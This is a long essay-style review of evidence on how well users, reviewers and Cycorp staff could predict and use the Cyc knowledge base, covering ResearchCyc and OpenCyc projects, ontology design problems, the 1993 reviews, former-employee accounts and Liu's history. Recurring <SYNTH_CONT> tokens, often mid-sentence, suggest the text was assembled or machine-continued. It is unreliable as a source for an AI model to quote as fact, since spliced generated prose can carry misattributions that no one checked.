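The checks also missed many errors. Most raters judged about 10 percent of the placements that Cyc accepted to be neither correct nor close. If the sample of 100 was typical, about 3,500 of the new concepts are in the wrong place, compared with about 4,100 assertions that Cyc rightly rejected.

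In *Bill Gates is not a Parking Meter*, Legg and Sarjant describe how they discovered the value of these rejections. Cyc kept rejecting one assertion, and they thought they had found a bug before they realised that the rejection was correct. They had failed to predict what Cyc would do, but they could understand the reason afterwards.

That success depended on a small part of the knowledge base. Cyc had only several thousand explicit disjointness statements, but each applies to everything below its two collections. The one about living things and artifacts, which ruled out "Algerian" as a place, also proves that Bill Gates isn't a parking meter. Legg and Sarjant contrast this with the complex common-sense rules that Cyc's staff had worked hard to write, which were "almost never" used or else slowed the search for answers. They give no count, but Sharma and Forbus's results also suggest that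 many rules did more harm than good in a limited search. A person may therefore be able to predict much of what Cyc rejects by learning its main categories, without reading most of its rules.

### How far a partial release can stand for all of Cyc

In 2008 Medelyan and Legg estimated that OpenCyc contained the top 40 percent of Cyc and ResearchCyc over 80 percent, but they did not explain the basis for these figures. How much we can infer about the full system from a test of a release depends on what the test found.

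If a release contains an assertion, the full system presumably contained it too. The same is true of a set of contradictory assertions, since adding more assertions doesn't remove a contradiction in classical logic. But the full system may contain something that is missing from the release, because Cycorp may have left it out. A conclusion that rests on a default is also uncertain, because the full system may contain an exception.

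Cox's failures probably weren't mainly due to what Cycorp left out of ResearchCyc. Suppose the full system had everything needed for his 20 examples, each example needed three pieces of knowledge, and ResearchCyc contained a random 80 percent of the full system. ResearchCyc would then have all three pieces for about half the examples (0.8 cubed), so about ten should have worked, but far fewer did. Cycorp didn't choose the omissions at random, but it would have had to leave out a great deal of ordinary vocabulary to cause this many failures.

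The tests are less informative about later versions of Cyc. The 2005 group worked with about a million assertions, or about 4 percent of the 24.5 million reported for 2017. If most of the growth came from imported facts, the releases may have contained a much larger share of Cyc's rules than of its assertions, but an outsider would need a breakdown of the 2017 total to check.

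## Reports from researchers who tried to use Cyc

Several researchers who built on Cyc have described the work of finding the right term and working out where a new assertion belonged. Test scores measure how often a program gets something useful out of Cyc, but not how long this work took. The researchers seldom timed or counted anything either, so their accounts are most useful for identifying what went wrong and why.

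### Improving web searches with ResearchCyc

In *Improving web-query processing through semantic knowledge*, Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran (2008) used ResearchCyc to make web searches more precise. When a word in a search had several meanings, the user chose the right one. The program then expanded the search using what ResearchCyc contained about that concept, and used the other meanings to exclude pages.

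Suppose someone searches for "python food" and chooses the snake rather than the programming language. The program might turn the search into this:

```
python food snake -programming
```

So the program has to get from a word to the concepts it could stand for, then from a concept back to the words people use on web pages. ResearchCyc's programming interface had a function for the first step, `getDenotationsOf`, but the documentation didn't mention it. Conesa and colleagues found it by reading the interface's source code. They also couldn't get the interface to run on Windows XP or Debian Linux.

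In the second step, some expanded searches worked badly because ResearchCyc had few synonyms and its terms weren't always the ones people commonly use. Medelyan and Legg had the same problem when looking up terms in Cyc, where a search for "Casino" failed to find `Casino-TheMovie`.

ResearchCyc lacked some concepts. In the search "drink mate Barcelona", the user wants a South American tea, but ResearchCyc had no concept for it. A user who sees a list of meanings for "mate" can at least notice that the tea is missing, instead of having to guess why the results were poor.

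Another failure came from the way the program used ResearchCyc. Someone searches for "Clinton hobbies" and chooses Bill Clinton from a list that also includes Hillary and Chelsea Clinton. The program treats the other two as unwanted meanings and excludes pages that mention them. But a page about Bill Clinton's hobbies may well mention his wife or daughter. Excluding other meanings works for "python" because snakes have little to do with programming. Conesa and colleagues blamed ResearchCyc for not distinguishing how closely such items are related. That is only partly fair, since a program could have checked for family relationships before excluding a name, if ResearchCyc recorded them.

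Despite these problems, they considered the project a success and called the preliminary results encouraging, though they wanted to test more kinds of searches. They proposed several remedies:

- combining ResearchCyc with WordNet, the dictionary database, and with facts from the web
- choosing the right meaning of a word automatically
- adding more rules of thumb for expanding searches
- connecting ResearchCyc to other ontologies and search engines

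The prototype already used WordNet, so the encouraging results are some evidence for the first remedy. The others were plans for future work, and none of them would have fixed the documentation.

### Links that help nobody find a context

The same three researchers wrote two papers about ResearchCyc itself, *Experiences Using the ResearchCyc Upper Level Ontology* (2007) and *Usability of upper level ontologies* (2010). One of their main complaints was about the hierarchy of microtheories. By 2010 Cyc had over 20,000 of these contexts, some of them 50 levels below the top. Conesa and colleagues called working out the hierarchy "difficult, manual, and error prone".

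Part of the difficulty came from redundant links. Their example is ClothingGMt, a context for general information about clothing. It inherits from the top context, BaseKB, in two ways:

```
ClothingGMt → ArtifactGMt → ArtifactGVocabularyMt → BaseKB
ClothingGMt → BaseKB
```

The second line is redundant for the engine, because the first already makes everything in BaseKB visible. But they found that every context in ResearchCyc had such a direct link to BaseKB. So someone who asks for the contexts immediately below BaseKB, hoping for a short list of main topics, gets the name of every context, and reading 20,000 names at two seconds each takes 11 hours.

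Software can remove this obstacle by hiding a direct link whenever a longer chain connects the same two contexts. This doesn't change which assertions are visible from any context. The list below BaseKB would then contain only the contexts that have no other route to it. Redundant links cause more problems in a large hierarchy, but they aren't an unavoidable result of its size.

Even a trained ontologist may need several minutes to choose a context for an assertion, and a better display would help less with this. It would shorten the search for candidate contexts, but the ontologist would still have to decide which assumptions the assertion depends on and which context has the same ones.

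### Where to put a published letter

Size explains much less of the experience of Stuart Aitken, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, who worked with an ontology of about 3,000 terms derived from Cyc. *Extending the HPKB-Upper-Level Ontology* (Aitken, 1998) describes adding a few concepts to this ontology, which DARPA supplied to its contractors. He needed to describe sources of information, such as web pages and government reports, so that a system could judge which ones might answer a question about a political crisis.

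The ontology already had about 20 kinds of what it called information-bearing things, including books, maps and databases. It had no term for a web page. Aitken added one, along with terms for letters and emails. Most letters are private, so he put them under an existing class for unpublished text:

```
(genls Letter NonPublishedText)
```

Cyc classed letters as unpublished text, and nothing could be both unpublished text and published material. Because some letters appear in print, one researcher had to create a separate class, PublishedLetter, which couldn't be part of Letter. As a result, a letter had to change class when a newspaper printed it, though only its status had changed. A rule about letters, for example that each has a sender, also wouldn't cover the published ones.

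Aitken traced the problem to the ontology's design. The hierarchy mixed classes that described what a thing is, such as a book, with classes that described a property it might gain or lose, such as being published. One solution was to delete the assertion about unpublished text, so that a letter could be either published or unpublished.

On a closer look, he found other oddities. The ontology divided information-bearing things into seven classes at the first level, but one was already a subclass of another, and several made no distinction that the others didn't already make. He thought only three were really separate. He remarked that the redundancy hardly mattered to the running system but made the design harder to understand. The same is true of the extra links to BaseKB.

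The ontology did come with written comments, and some were clear. One used a copy of *Moby Dick* to explain what it means to be "stufflike" in time but "objectlike" in space. The copy is still a copy of *Moby Dick* at any moment, but if you cut it into ten pieces, you don't get ten copies. Nearly every information source is like this, though, so a reader who understood the distinction still couldn't use it to decide where in the ontology a letter belonged.

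Aitken concluded that the designers should have recorded why they arranged the classes as they did, which comments on individual terms don't explain. He drew up a new arrangement and included his reasons for it. He believed that it would help other people extend the ontology consistently, but he didn't report anyone else trying it.

His case is good evidence that readable terms aren't enough. He could easily read "letter" and "unpublished text", and his assertion seemed reasonable, but he had trouble foreseeing what it would commit him to. He did diagnose the problem himself and propose a sensible repair, though he hadn't helped build the ontology. So an outsider could master a region of 20 classes, at least with some effort.

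### Asking OpenCyc about Shakespeare

In *Playing With Cyc*, a writer for IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of an engineers' association, describes downloading more than half a gigabyte of OpenCyc facts, software and documentation and looking around with no project in mind. OpenCyc could distinguish blowing things up from taking hostages and classify both as things terrorists do. It also recorded that Shakespeare was a poet, a dramatist, a human being and the title character of the film *Shakespeare in Love*, but it couldn't list his plays.

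Few people would have guessed this, since someone who finds a minor fact, such as the film, in a reference source normally infers that it covers the major ones too. The inference works for encyclopedias because their editors aim for balance. Cyc's contents reflect decades of different projects and sponsors, which probably explains why it covered terrorism so well. A few successful questions are therefore a poor guide to what else OpenCyc contains.

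The full Cyc may have contained the plays. The writer still thought OpenCyc would be a good starting point for someone adding some knowledge of the world to a computer game or a spam filter. Such a programmer can check the topics they need and ignore the rest.

### What Northwestern kept

Kenneth Forbus's group at Northwestern University, one of the longest-standing users of Cyc, gives the most favourable account. The group supplied the sketching program for Cycorp's KRAKEN tools in the early 2000s and was still building on Cyc's ontology in 2019. The group's own knowledge base, NextKB, incorporates the OpenCyc ontology. The group uses NextKB in CogSketch, a program that interprets people's sketches. Users can also open NextKB from Case Mapper, a tool for simulating how people reason by analogy.

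Forbus's group kept Cyc's concepts, relations and microtheories but used its own reasoning engine, FIRE, and its own browsing tools. It did this even though Forbus called OpenCyc's browser and reasoning engine "excellent" and advised people who wanted to experiment with massive amounts of knowledge to ask Cycorp for a licence. The group's work shows that people can use Cyc's ontology without its engine. Someone who uses NextKB doesn't need to know about Cyc's 1,100 modules or 150 search settings, though they do need to know how FIRE behaves.

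According to Forbus's five-page introduction, a newcomer has to understand three things to get started: collections, predicates (relations and functions) and microtheories. He doesn't claim that this is enough for expert work, and he says someone should write a whole book about the ontology. But his short list is plausible for a beginner because the same few ideas recur throughout Cyc.

Some of these ideas also make the ontology easier to predict. Inheritance between collections has no exceptions, so whatever is true of every member of Animal must be true of every cat. A reader who follows a `genls` link therefore doesn't have to worry that some distant assertion will cancel it, though Forbus notes that the link itself may hold only in certain contexts. For example, an intelligent robot might count as a person in one context but not in another. Forbus thinks ruling out exceptions was wise,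 since inheritance with exceptions is much harder to program correctly than it looks. Defaults can go in separate relations instead.

A single statement can also replace thousands. OpenCyc can mark a type of collection so that sibling collections of that type share no members. Biological groups have this mark, so the engine can infer that no dog is a cat without anyone having entered that fact. A hundred sibling species form 4,950 pairs, and a reader who understands the mark can predict the engine's answer for every pair.

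The introduction also contains what looks like a mistake by an expert. Forbus shows how Cyc shortens a common pattern of rule:

```
(relationAllExists covers-Generic Atmosphere Planet)
```

He explains this as "for every planet, there is an atmosphere that covers it". But in Cycorp's example about dogs, `(relationAllExistsCount Dog anatomicalPart Leg 4)`, "all" applies to the first collection, `Dog`, and "exists" applies to the second, `Leg`. On that pattern, the assertion about atmospheres means that every atmosphere covers some planet, which would be true even if some planets had no atmosphere. If this is a slip, it's an easy one to make, even after long experience, because both readings sound true and the English words don't show which collection is which.

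### Comparisons with smaller ontologies

A user who wants general concepts doesn't have to choose Cyc. Two groups compared it with alternatives, mainly from published descriptions.

In *Toward the Use of an Upper Ontology* (2004), Semy, Pulvermacher and Obrst compared the most general part of Cyc with SUMO and DOLCE. All three supply broad concepts, such as object and event, that other people can build on. The researchers, who worked at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that advises the US government, judged each ontology's licence, structure and maturity. They objected that most of Cyc was proprietary and that OpenCyc had no rules, which they considered important for defining its terms. They also found Cyc's general concepts so closely tied to the rest of the knowledge base that they would be hard to use alone.

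If Smith was right that even a complete list of assertions doesn't fully show what a symbol means, users of OpenCyc could learn even less from their list, because it lacked the rules.

MITRE's report also shows how hard it was to find out what each release contained. It describes Cyc's general ontology as having over 6,000 concepts and 60,000 assertions, and OpenCyc as much smaller. But those are the published figures for the first version of OpenCyc. The researchers were experienced and set out to compare the options carefully, so the confusion probably came from the information available to them.

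They thought that even experienced knowledge engineers would find any such ontology hard to use, because it comes with little guidance on what its choices imply. For example, they discuss whether a vase and its clay are two objects or one. If they are two, the vase ceases to exist when it breaks and the clay remains, but if they are one, the same object has only lost its shape. Museum software that counts the things in a display case could get different totals depending on the choice. Cyc's mistake about the melted bronze statue also involved confusing an object with its material.

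Semy and colleagues preferred DOLCE as a conceptual guide, partly because they considered it better grounded in formal analysis. But they hadn't yet tested any of the three ontologies with people building real systems, and they called for an experiment.

In *A Comparison of Upper Ontologies* (2006), Mascardi, Cordì and Rosso compared seven ontologies and asked their developers to check the descriptions. A Cycorp director checked the one for Cyc. The researchers ran out of time to try the ontologies themselves, so their report is mostly useful for its figures. The table below adds the time a person would need to read each ontology at a minute per statement.

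| Ontology | Terms | Statements | Reading time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DOLCE | about 100 | about 100 | under 2 hours |
| SUMO | about 1,000 | about 4,000 | 67 hours |
| SUMO with its specialised extensions | 20,000 | 60,000 | 1,000 hours |
| Cyc | over 300,000 | nearly 3 million | 50,000 hours, or 25 working years |

Cyc's total in the table includes its specialised knowledge, so the totals aren't directly comparable. Still, one person can read all of SUMO's general part, which its developers kept small for that reason, while nobody can read all of Cyc. But a smaller ontology leaves more for the user to write. DOLCE's hundred terms, for example, don't cover pitchers, pipelines or presidents.

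Mascardi and colleagues also report that Cyc had links to about 12,000 of WordNet's groups of synonyms, while SUMO's developers had linked SUMO to all of them by hand. MITRE had reported about 100,000 groups in an earlier version of WordNet. This supports the complaint about missing synonyms and shows that Cyc's size didn't cause the problem. SUMO was far smaller but easier to search with ordinary words.

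### Which difficulties practice would remove

We can't infer from these accounts how a typical user would fare. The three papers by Conesa and colleagues seem to describe one project, so they count as a single observation. People who give up on a system in the first week rarely publish a paper about it, which biases the published record in Cyc's favour, but people who find it easy have little reason to write about usability, which biases the record against it. Forbus's group may also have continued with Cyc because it suited their research unusually well. None of the users gave a second group the same task with a different ontology, so we can't say how many of the difficulties were specific to Cyc.

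The accounts are better evidence about causes, because several describe a problem in enough detail to work out what would have prevented it.

| Difficulty | Main cause | Would practice remove it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undocumented functions | Poor documentation | Yes, once someone finds them |
| Interface failed on some computers | Faulty or unsuitable software | No |
| Redundant links between contexts | Poor display, made worse by size | Partly |
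| Unclear reasons for the arrangement of classes | Poor documentation | Partly |
| No rules in OpenCyc | Restricted access | No |
| Missing words and concepts | Incomplete coverage | No, but users learn where the gaps are |
| Order of a relation's arguments | Notation | Mostly |
| Choosing a context for a new assertion | Size, and unstated assumptions | Partly |

Cyc's size was the main cause of surprisingly few of these problems. Some would have been reduced by a larger Cyc, which might have included the tea or Shakespeare's plays. Better documentation would have helped both Conesa's group and Aitken, at a small fraction of the cost of writing the knowledge base. Cycorp could also have removed some obstacles by releasing more of Cyc, but it would have given away part of what it sold.

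Practice would help most with notation. Someone who uses `isa`, `genls` and microtheories every day will stop having to look them up, as with a programming language. Practice helps less with decisions that depend on the assumptions behind thousands of other assertions. The clearest example is choosing a context, which Conesa and colleagues reported took several minutes even for someone with practice. If each choice took three minutes, choosing contexts for a thousand new assertions would take 50 hours.

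## What visitors, reviewers and former staff reported

Some of the difficulties that OpenCyc and ResearchCyc users had may have come from what Cycorp left out of those versions. A few outsiders saw the full system, and Cycorp's staff worked with it every day. Their accounts contain hardly any measurements, and they had very different access to Cyc and different reasons to praise or criticise it.

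### Vaughan Pratt's visit

In 1994, the year Cyc became a commercial company, the Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt went to see it and prepared a list of everyday questions to ask. Shawn Stoffer (2000), in *CYC: Building HAL*, a student paper, summarises Pratt's report of the visit. Pratt found Cyc impressive as an experiment but a bit unstable, and hardly mature enough to work outside "a very specific and limited range of behaviors". He never got the opportunity to put his list to Cyc. These questions were typical:

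- If Tom is taller than Dick by 3 inches, and Dick is taller than Harry by 2, what is the difference in height between Tom and Harry?
- Is it possible for Tom to be taller than himself?
- Could Tom be shorter than Dick?

A person who can answer the first question will find the other two trivial, but a knowledge base needs different assertions for each. The first needs a rule for adding differences in height. The second needs a rule that if x is taller than y, then y isn't taller than x, which implies that Tom can't be taller than himself. The third also needs a link between "taller" and "shorter". A knowledge base that contained only the rule for adding differences would correctly answer "five inches" but couldn't answer whether Tom can be taller than himself. Pratt would have had to ask all three questions to find out which of these assertions Cyc contained.

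Nobody tried the list on Cyc, so the visit doesn't show that Cyc would have failed on it, or whether the builders could have predicted the results.

Pratt, a computer scientist, concluded that his expectations of what Cyc could do had been too high. He had formed them from what people told him about Cyc, so this is some evidence that outsiders couldn't work out its coverage from public descriptions.

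People were still arguing about Pratt's 1994 visit in 2001. In a mailing-list exchange, *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, one participant thought that if Pratt wanted objective measures of progress, he should create them himself. Another thought Pratt had been politely telling Lenat to stop making claims he couldn't back up, and that Cyc, with half a million rules, clearly hadn't been useful for applying common sense in 1994. The visit doesn't fully support the claim about Cyc, because questions Pratt didn't ask can't count as failures. The first participant overlooked that Pratt had already written a test, which only the project's own staff could run in 1994.

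### The 1993 reviews and Copeland's objections

Lenat and Guha had described Cyc's design in a 1990 book, *Building Large Knowledge-Based Systems*. According to dblp's contents listing, *Artificial Intelligence, Volume 61*, one 1993 issue of the journal carried six reviews of the book, 90 pages in all, and a 26-page reply from Guha and Lenat. One reviewer was Drew McDermott, who had warned in 1976 about programmers misled by their own names for things. Before Pratt's visit, Elkan and Greiner had also discussed, in *Book Review*, the design of Cyc's language and how to validate claims about Cyc's performance.

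In part of their reply, Lenat and Guha discussed the book's dust jacket, which credited them with the second edition, dated 1997, of a handbook for ontological engineers. *Evaluating CYC* (Davis, 2016) recounts that they said the publisher had made the joke without telling them, but that "something along those lines is exactly what's wanted". Cycorp later wrote an internal manual with nearly the same title, but Davis complained in 2016 that even the first edition of the handbook had never appeared. It seems that only staff received the kind of guide that Lenat and Guha agreed people needed.

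Copeland examined the same design in 1997 and set his objections against the builders' solutions. One objection concerned contradictions. When Cyc found one, it traced the two conclusions back to their premises and tried to reject a premise, using staff notes on which were most likely to be wrong. If that failed, it compared the two arguments using a list of preferences, one of which favoured the argument with more "causal flavour".

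Guha had offered this preference as a solution to a well-known puzzle that McDermott and Steve Hanks published in 1986:

1. An assassin loads a gun while Freda is alive.
2. Two minutes later, he fires it at her head.
3. Loaded guns normally stay loaded until someone fires them.
4. Living people normally stay alive.
5. Anyone shot in the head with a loaded gun dies.

Everyone concludes that Freda dies. But the five statements also fit a story in which the gun somehow became unloaded and she survived. The first story breaks default 4 and the second breaks default 3, so counting exceptions doesn't decide between them. Guha's solution was to prefer the story with fewer changes that Cyc couldn't explain. Cyc has an assertion that being shot with a loaded gun causes death. If it has no assertion about what causes a gun to become unloaded, it concludes that Freda dies.

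Copeland pointed out that if an ontologist adds that removing the bullets causes a gun to be unloaded, the preference no longer favours either story, because Cyc then has a causal assertion for each change. Nobody in the story removed any bullets, but Guha's method checks only whether Cyc has a suitable causal assertion, not whether the cause occurred.

This is a more serious problem than the standby generator that reversed a conclusion about a vaccination. A careful person who learned about the generator would have changed their answer too, but nobody would change their mind about Freda on learning that people can unload guns. An ontologist could not predict that this assertion matters without knowing how the engine compares explanations. However, Copeland was working from published descriptions, and the running system may have had other rules that would have broken the tie.

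His second objection was that Cyc would often fail to draw obviously correct inferences. Suppose Cyc has the assertion that either a storm or a digger caused a power cut. A person would conclude that something caused it, but Cyc might be unable to. Guha and Lenat had themselves said that they guaranteed the general inference mechanism would find conclusions only when the assertions were Horn clauses. These are roughly plain facts and if-then rules with a single definite conclusion, so "either the storm or the digger" isn't one. The limit makes Cyc weaker, but publishing it helps people recognise which questions may fail.

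Copeland also predicted that mistakes in the ontology would disrupt Cyc as it grew. Lenat and Guha had defined a substance as the set of all its instances, so gold was the set of all gold things. By that definition, if God destroyed all the gold in the universe except Copeland's teeth, gold would be the set of his teeth. Later evidence is mixed. The mistake about the melted bronze statue supports his prediction, but staff seldom had to revise the most general part of the ontology. They may also have avoided revising it because so much depended on it.

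### Davis's plan for an evaluation

Davis and Marcus complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc. A year later, Davis set out what one should contain. He had a professional stake in the question because he had written his own book on representing common sense, which the 1993 journal issue reviewed alongside Lenat and Guha's. He wanted the evaluation to show researchers what Cyc could do, not to grade it or compare it with a rival. His reason was that hardly any of them used Cyc, which he likened to mathematicians ignoring Mathematica and trying to extract their algebra from Wikipedia.

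According to Davis, Cyc is unusually hard to evaluate. A translation program has a task, so people can judge its translations, but Cyc has no single task, and an outsider who writes a set of problems can't tell which ones are a fair test. There is also a difference between two measures:

```
precision = true assertions in the base / all assertions in the base
recall    = relevant facts in the base / all relevant facts
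```

Davis presumed that Cyc's precision was close to 1 because people had written its assertions by hand. Recall is much harder to measure because nobody has a list of all the facts that make up common sense. A knowledge base with 20 million of these facts has a recall of 40 percent if there are 50 million in total, and 4 percent if there are 500 million.

He may have been too generous about precision, which he didn't measure either. He suspected that staff might have used the same symbol in slightly different senses, so that one assertion is true in one sense and another is true in a different sense. For example, "inpatient" had different meanings in the two hospital contexts. Sampling single assertions wouldn't reveal this, because a reader would probably interpret each one in the sense that makes it true.

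His proposed test starts with a set of common-sense questions and asks the following about each:

- Does Cyc contain the knowledge needed for the answer?
- If it does, can the engine reach the answer?
- If the engine fails, is its method too weak, does it take too long, or does it prefer a wrong answer?
- If the knowledge is missing, how much work would it take to add it without making other answers worse?

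He wanted separate estimates of the work for experienced staff and for an outside engineer. The difference would be a useful measure of how much someone has to learn about Cyc before changing it safely.

Davis also asked Cycorp to publish more examples, with variants that show why irrelevant rules don't mislead Cyc. He called the number published so far "astonishingly small". He thought most of the published examples only combined category membership with constraints on what kind of thing can fill a role, as in the proof that the Earth can't run a marathon.

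The outside evaluation would have needed four or five specialists for several months each, perhaps the same number of part-time consultants, and about two months from someone at Cycorp. Even at four person-years, it would have taken 0.2 percent of the estimated 2,000 person-years that Cycorp put into Cyc. Lenat doesn't appear to have published a response to the plan. His 2023 paper with Marcus gives some of the overview Davis wanted, such as how the engine is organised, but it isn't a systematic evaluation.

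### The tests that Cycorp ran itself

Cycorp tested Cyc internally. Jarrold's *Using an Ontology to Evaluate a Large Rule Based Ontology* describes the Cyc Testing System, which ran four kinds of validation tests and gave staff feedback as they developed the knowledge base. Jarrold, who worked in educational psychology, compared evaluating such a system to giving tests to people. DARPA's contractors and Project Halo's chemistry professors had also graded some of Cyc's answers, but outsiders lack a published account of how the whole system performed.

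In 2019 a Cycorp employee wrote on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, that the company had a couple of thousand common-sense test questions. One was whether a person would dislike touching an incandescent bulb while the lamp is on. Cyc answered yes and gave an explanation of more than twenty lines. Most of the lines are clear, such as the rule that an incandescent bulb is too hot to touch when it is on. Others are much harder to interpret, including one about pain covering "all points in some discomfort" and one that makes a part a physical part of itself.

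Someone who read this explanation objected that the bulb would still be hot just after a person turned off the lamp, and thought Cyc would conclude that the person wouldn't mind touching it. The explanation does leave out the fact that bulbs take time to cool, but the prediction doesn't follow. The rule covers only bulbs that are on, and nothing in the explanation implies that a bulb is cool as soon as it is off. Cyc might give no answer, or it might have a rule about cooling that it didn't need for the first question. The reader understood the explanation well enough to find a possible gap, but had no good basis for predicting the next answer.

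The employee replied that staff choose how much detail to include, usually the level at which a person would think about an object, because otherwise Cyc would have to reason about atoms. This policy is reasonable, but someone trying to predict Cyc's answers would have to know what level of detail the staff had chosen.

### What a former employee said about the code and the assertions

The most detailed inside account comes from the same 2019 discussion, where someone using the name catpolice answered questions and said they had recently worked at Cycorp for a few years. Readers can't verify who this was, but the account agrees with Cycorp's own descriptions on many technical points, such as contexts, exceptions to defaults, and the staff's decision to give up numerical probabilities. The writer also praised much about the company, describing everyone there as very smart and crediting it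 with real advances in building inference engines.

The harshest remarks are about the software. catpolice called the code "the biggest mess I have ever seen by an order of magnitude", and described spending whole days looking through systems that did mostly the same job. People had written some of them 20 years apart and hadn't recorded which ones still worked. All the programmers wanted to rewrite the inference engine, though they disagreed about how.

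If this account is accurate, the staff would have had trouble predicting the engine's behaviour by reading its code. But duplicated programs don't imply duplicated or false assertions, and the account includes no claim that Cyc's assertions were often wrong or contradictory.

It does raise two problems with the knowledge base itself. One is that there were many copies. Each ontologist could run a copy, change it, and send the changes to central copies. The copies sometimes became too different from each other, and customers received project-specific versions. Staff had mostly finished a tool to manage the copies, similar to software developers' version-control programs, but few had adopted it. An ontologist who had read an assertion in one copy therefore couldn't assume that a query run on another copy would use it.

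The other problem is that, according to catpolice, much of Cyc's output on client projects came from algorithms that staff had built by hand, in either the inference engine or the ontology. catpolice had joined after Lenat explained that Cyc reasoned from common-sense principles and wasn't just a logical system written to imitate a fixed procedure.

Here is an invented example of an algorithm in the ontology. Suppose a client wants to know which of its warehouses to close. Cyc could reason from general rules about rents, distances and demand. If the demonstration is tomorrow and this isn't working, a programmer could divide the job into steps and write rules like this one:

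```
(implies (and (passedStep2 ?W)
              (lowestStep3Score ?W))
         (shouldClose ?W))
```

This shortcut is a legitimate CycL rule, and it would count as an assertion in any published total. Its author can predict its effect more easily than the result of twenty interacting defaults. But a colleague who sees the demonstration without having read the rule may infer that Cyc has general principles about closing buildings, and expect it to give sensible advice about a hospital. It can't, because the earlier steps work only for warehouses.

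According to catpolice, Lenat was sometimes confused about why a task was hard because he misunderstood how Cyc worked. Programmers with a deadline wrote code to produce the answers he expected Cyc to derive, and didn't tell him. Staff had radically different ideas about what Cyc was good at and even how it worked.

This is the most direct testimony about predictability, because Lenat had worked on Cyc longer than anyone. Still, the head of any software company can lose track of how its code works, so the story may have little to do with hand-written logic. Lenat also spoke openly about Cyc's task-specific programs, describing over a thousand specialised modules, mainly as a way to reach answers faster. The disagreement is over how often they supplied answers that the general assertions couldn't have supported. Cycorp could settle this by switching off the rules and modules written for a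 particular project and counting how many of that project's answers Cyc still gives.

Some parts of the account deserve less weight. catpolice suspected that a simpler system might often do 90 percent as well for half the effort, but admitted they had kept away from customers. They also warned that their memory was unreliable on some questions about how Cyc handles uncertainty.

### Other people who worked on Cyc

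Two people who said they were current employees answered questions alongside catpolice, mostly about contracts, programming languages and logic. The one who described the common-sense tests was more favourable about the contents, writing that Cyc had a good amount of common-sense knowledge, but warned that a random sample might contain less of it than people hoped. Clients paid for specialised knowledge, and staff could quickly enter material that somebody had already classified. This may explain why another participant remembered OpenCyc as full of fine distinctions between tapeworms and fungi.

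That warning is credible because it comes from someone with a reason to defend the company. It also matters for judging coverage, because a random sample of a thousand assertions could give an accurate picture of the average assertion but a poor one of how well Cyc covers daily life.

One early staff member, who worked with Lenat and Guha from about 1985 to 1989, was more critical of the assertions. This person scrapped the original implementation and designed much of its replacement, but recalled becoming dissatisfied with some of the arbitrariness of the knowledge base. Staff re-entered the knowledge in CycL around 1990, so the criticism may not apply to later versions.

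No former employee appears to have publicly contradicted the account of hand-built algorithms. This is only weak confirmation, because those who still have friends at the company or signed client confidentiality agreements have good reasons to stay out of such arguments.

### Yuxi Liu's essay

Yuxi Liu's *Cyc* (2025), which first appeared on the blog *Yuxi on the Wired*, is the longest outside history of the project. It is an obituary for Cyc as an attempt at artificial general intelligence, a machine that can handle the full range of problems people can. Liu also collected old papers, web pages and interviews in an archive on GitHub. The archive alone makes the essay valuable because, by Liu's account, Cycorp had removed most of its public material by about 2015.

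Liu's main finding, which the record supports, is that Lenat repeatedly predicted a breakthrough to self-directed learning that never came. Liu also found that academics had difficulty using Cyc and that it never competed on public benchmarks. The benchmark claim needs qualifying because outsiders graded Cyc in DARPA's trials and Project Halo, though these weren't permanent tests that any other group could rerun.

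The part of the essay most relevant to predictability is about the Automated Mathematician, a 1976 program that Lenat wrote before Cyc. It started with 115 concepts and about 250 rules of thumb, and appeared to rediscover ideas such as prime numbers. In 1984 Ritchie and Hanna argued that Lenat's published description didn't match how the program must have worked. In a paper replying to them, Lenat and John Seely Brown conceded that English phrases in Lenat's thesis, such as "not very often", stood for short pieces of code, and that they hadn't realised until writing the reply how much mathematical knowledge that code contained.

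Lenat took eight years to recognise one of the main reasons why a program he had written succeeded. The program was tiny compared with Cyc, and the English descriptions of its rules had helped to hide this from him. That gives good grounds to doubt that people who write a rule system automatically understand why it works, though a program that invents new concepts is probably harder to predict than one that answers questions.

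Other parts of the essay are polemical. Liu suspects Lenat may have lied about losing the program's source code, which turned up in a Stanford backup after Lenat's death, but doesn't show that Lenat knew the backup contained it. Liu credits Cyc with 30 million rules in the essay's short abstract but 30 million assertions in its longer summary. The difference matters because most assertions are simple facts, not rules.

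Liu also infers from the known commercial uses that Cyc's supposed intelligence gave it no advantage over conventional software. But those uses may not be representative. According to catpolice, clients insisted on keeping some of the most successful projects secret for fear of helping their competitors. Whether Cyc is generally intelligent is also a separate question from whether people can understand it.

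### Which witnesses to trust about predictability

The people with the most access to Cyc also tend to have the most to gain or lose. The table lists them in order of how much they can tell us about whether anyone could predict Cyc's answers.

| Witness | Access | Possible bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| catpolice | A few years on the staff | Pseudonymous, and left partly because of doubts about Cyc's goals |
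| Current employees | Daily work on the full system | Cycorp paid them |
| Lenat | Nearly four decades in charge | Founder and chief executive, and reportedly distant from daily work |
| Early member of staff | About four years, including much of the core software | Left disappointed, and remembers an old version |
| Pratt | One visit, known here at second hand | None obvious |
| Copeland and Davis | Mostly published descriptions | Each had his own views on how to approach common sense |
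| Liu | Documents | Argues that the project failed |

This section ranks Lenat below a pseudonymous employee as a source because it covers how Cyc behaved on ordinary projects. Lenat would rank first on what its designers intended.

If staff held incompatible beliefs about how Cyc worked, some of them must have been wrong, and they would have mispredicted any query for which those beliefs implied different answers. This is true no matter who was right, provided catpolice described the disagreements accurately. Pratt's surprise and the case of Freda make the conclusion more plausible because they come from people unconnected with that account. But none of these witnesses compared recorded predictions with results, so their testimony can't show how often anyone was wrong.

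It also doesn't rule out that individual programmers understood their own part of Cyc well. They did get demonstrations working by the next morning, but they could have done that with very little foresight, by running a query, looking at the answer and changing the rules until it came out right.

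## What deployed systems show

People who use Cyc at work have a practical reason to check whether its answers are right. Two applications have been described in detail, mostly by Cycorp's own staff. One is a system that found patients for heart researchers at the Cleveland Clinic, and the other is a store of information about terrorism.

### From a doctor's question to a formal query

*Harnessing Cyc to Answer Clinical Researchers' Ad Hoc Queries* (Lenat, Witbrock and colleagues, 2010) describes the hospital system, the Semantic Research Assistant (SRA). Six of the paper's eight authors worked at Cycorp and one at the clinic.

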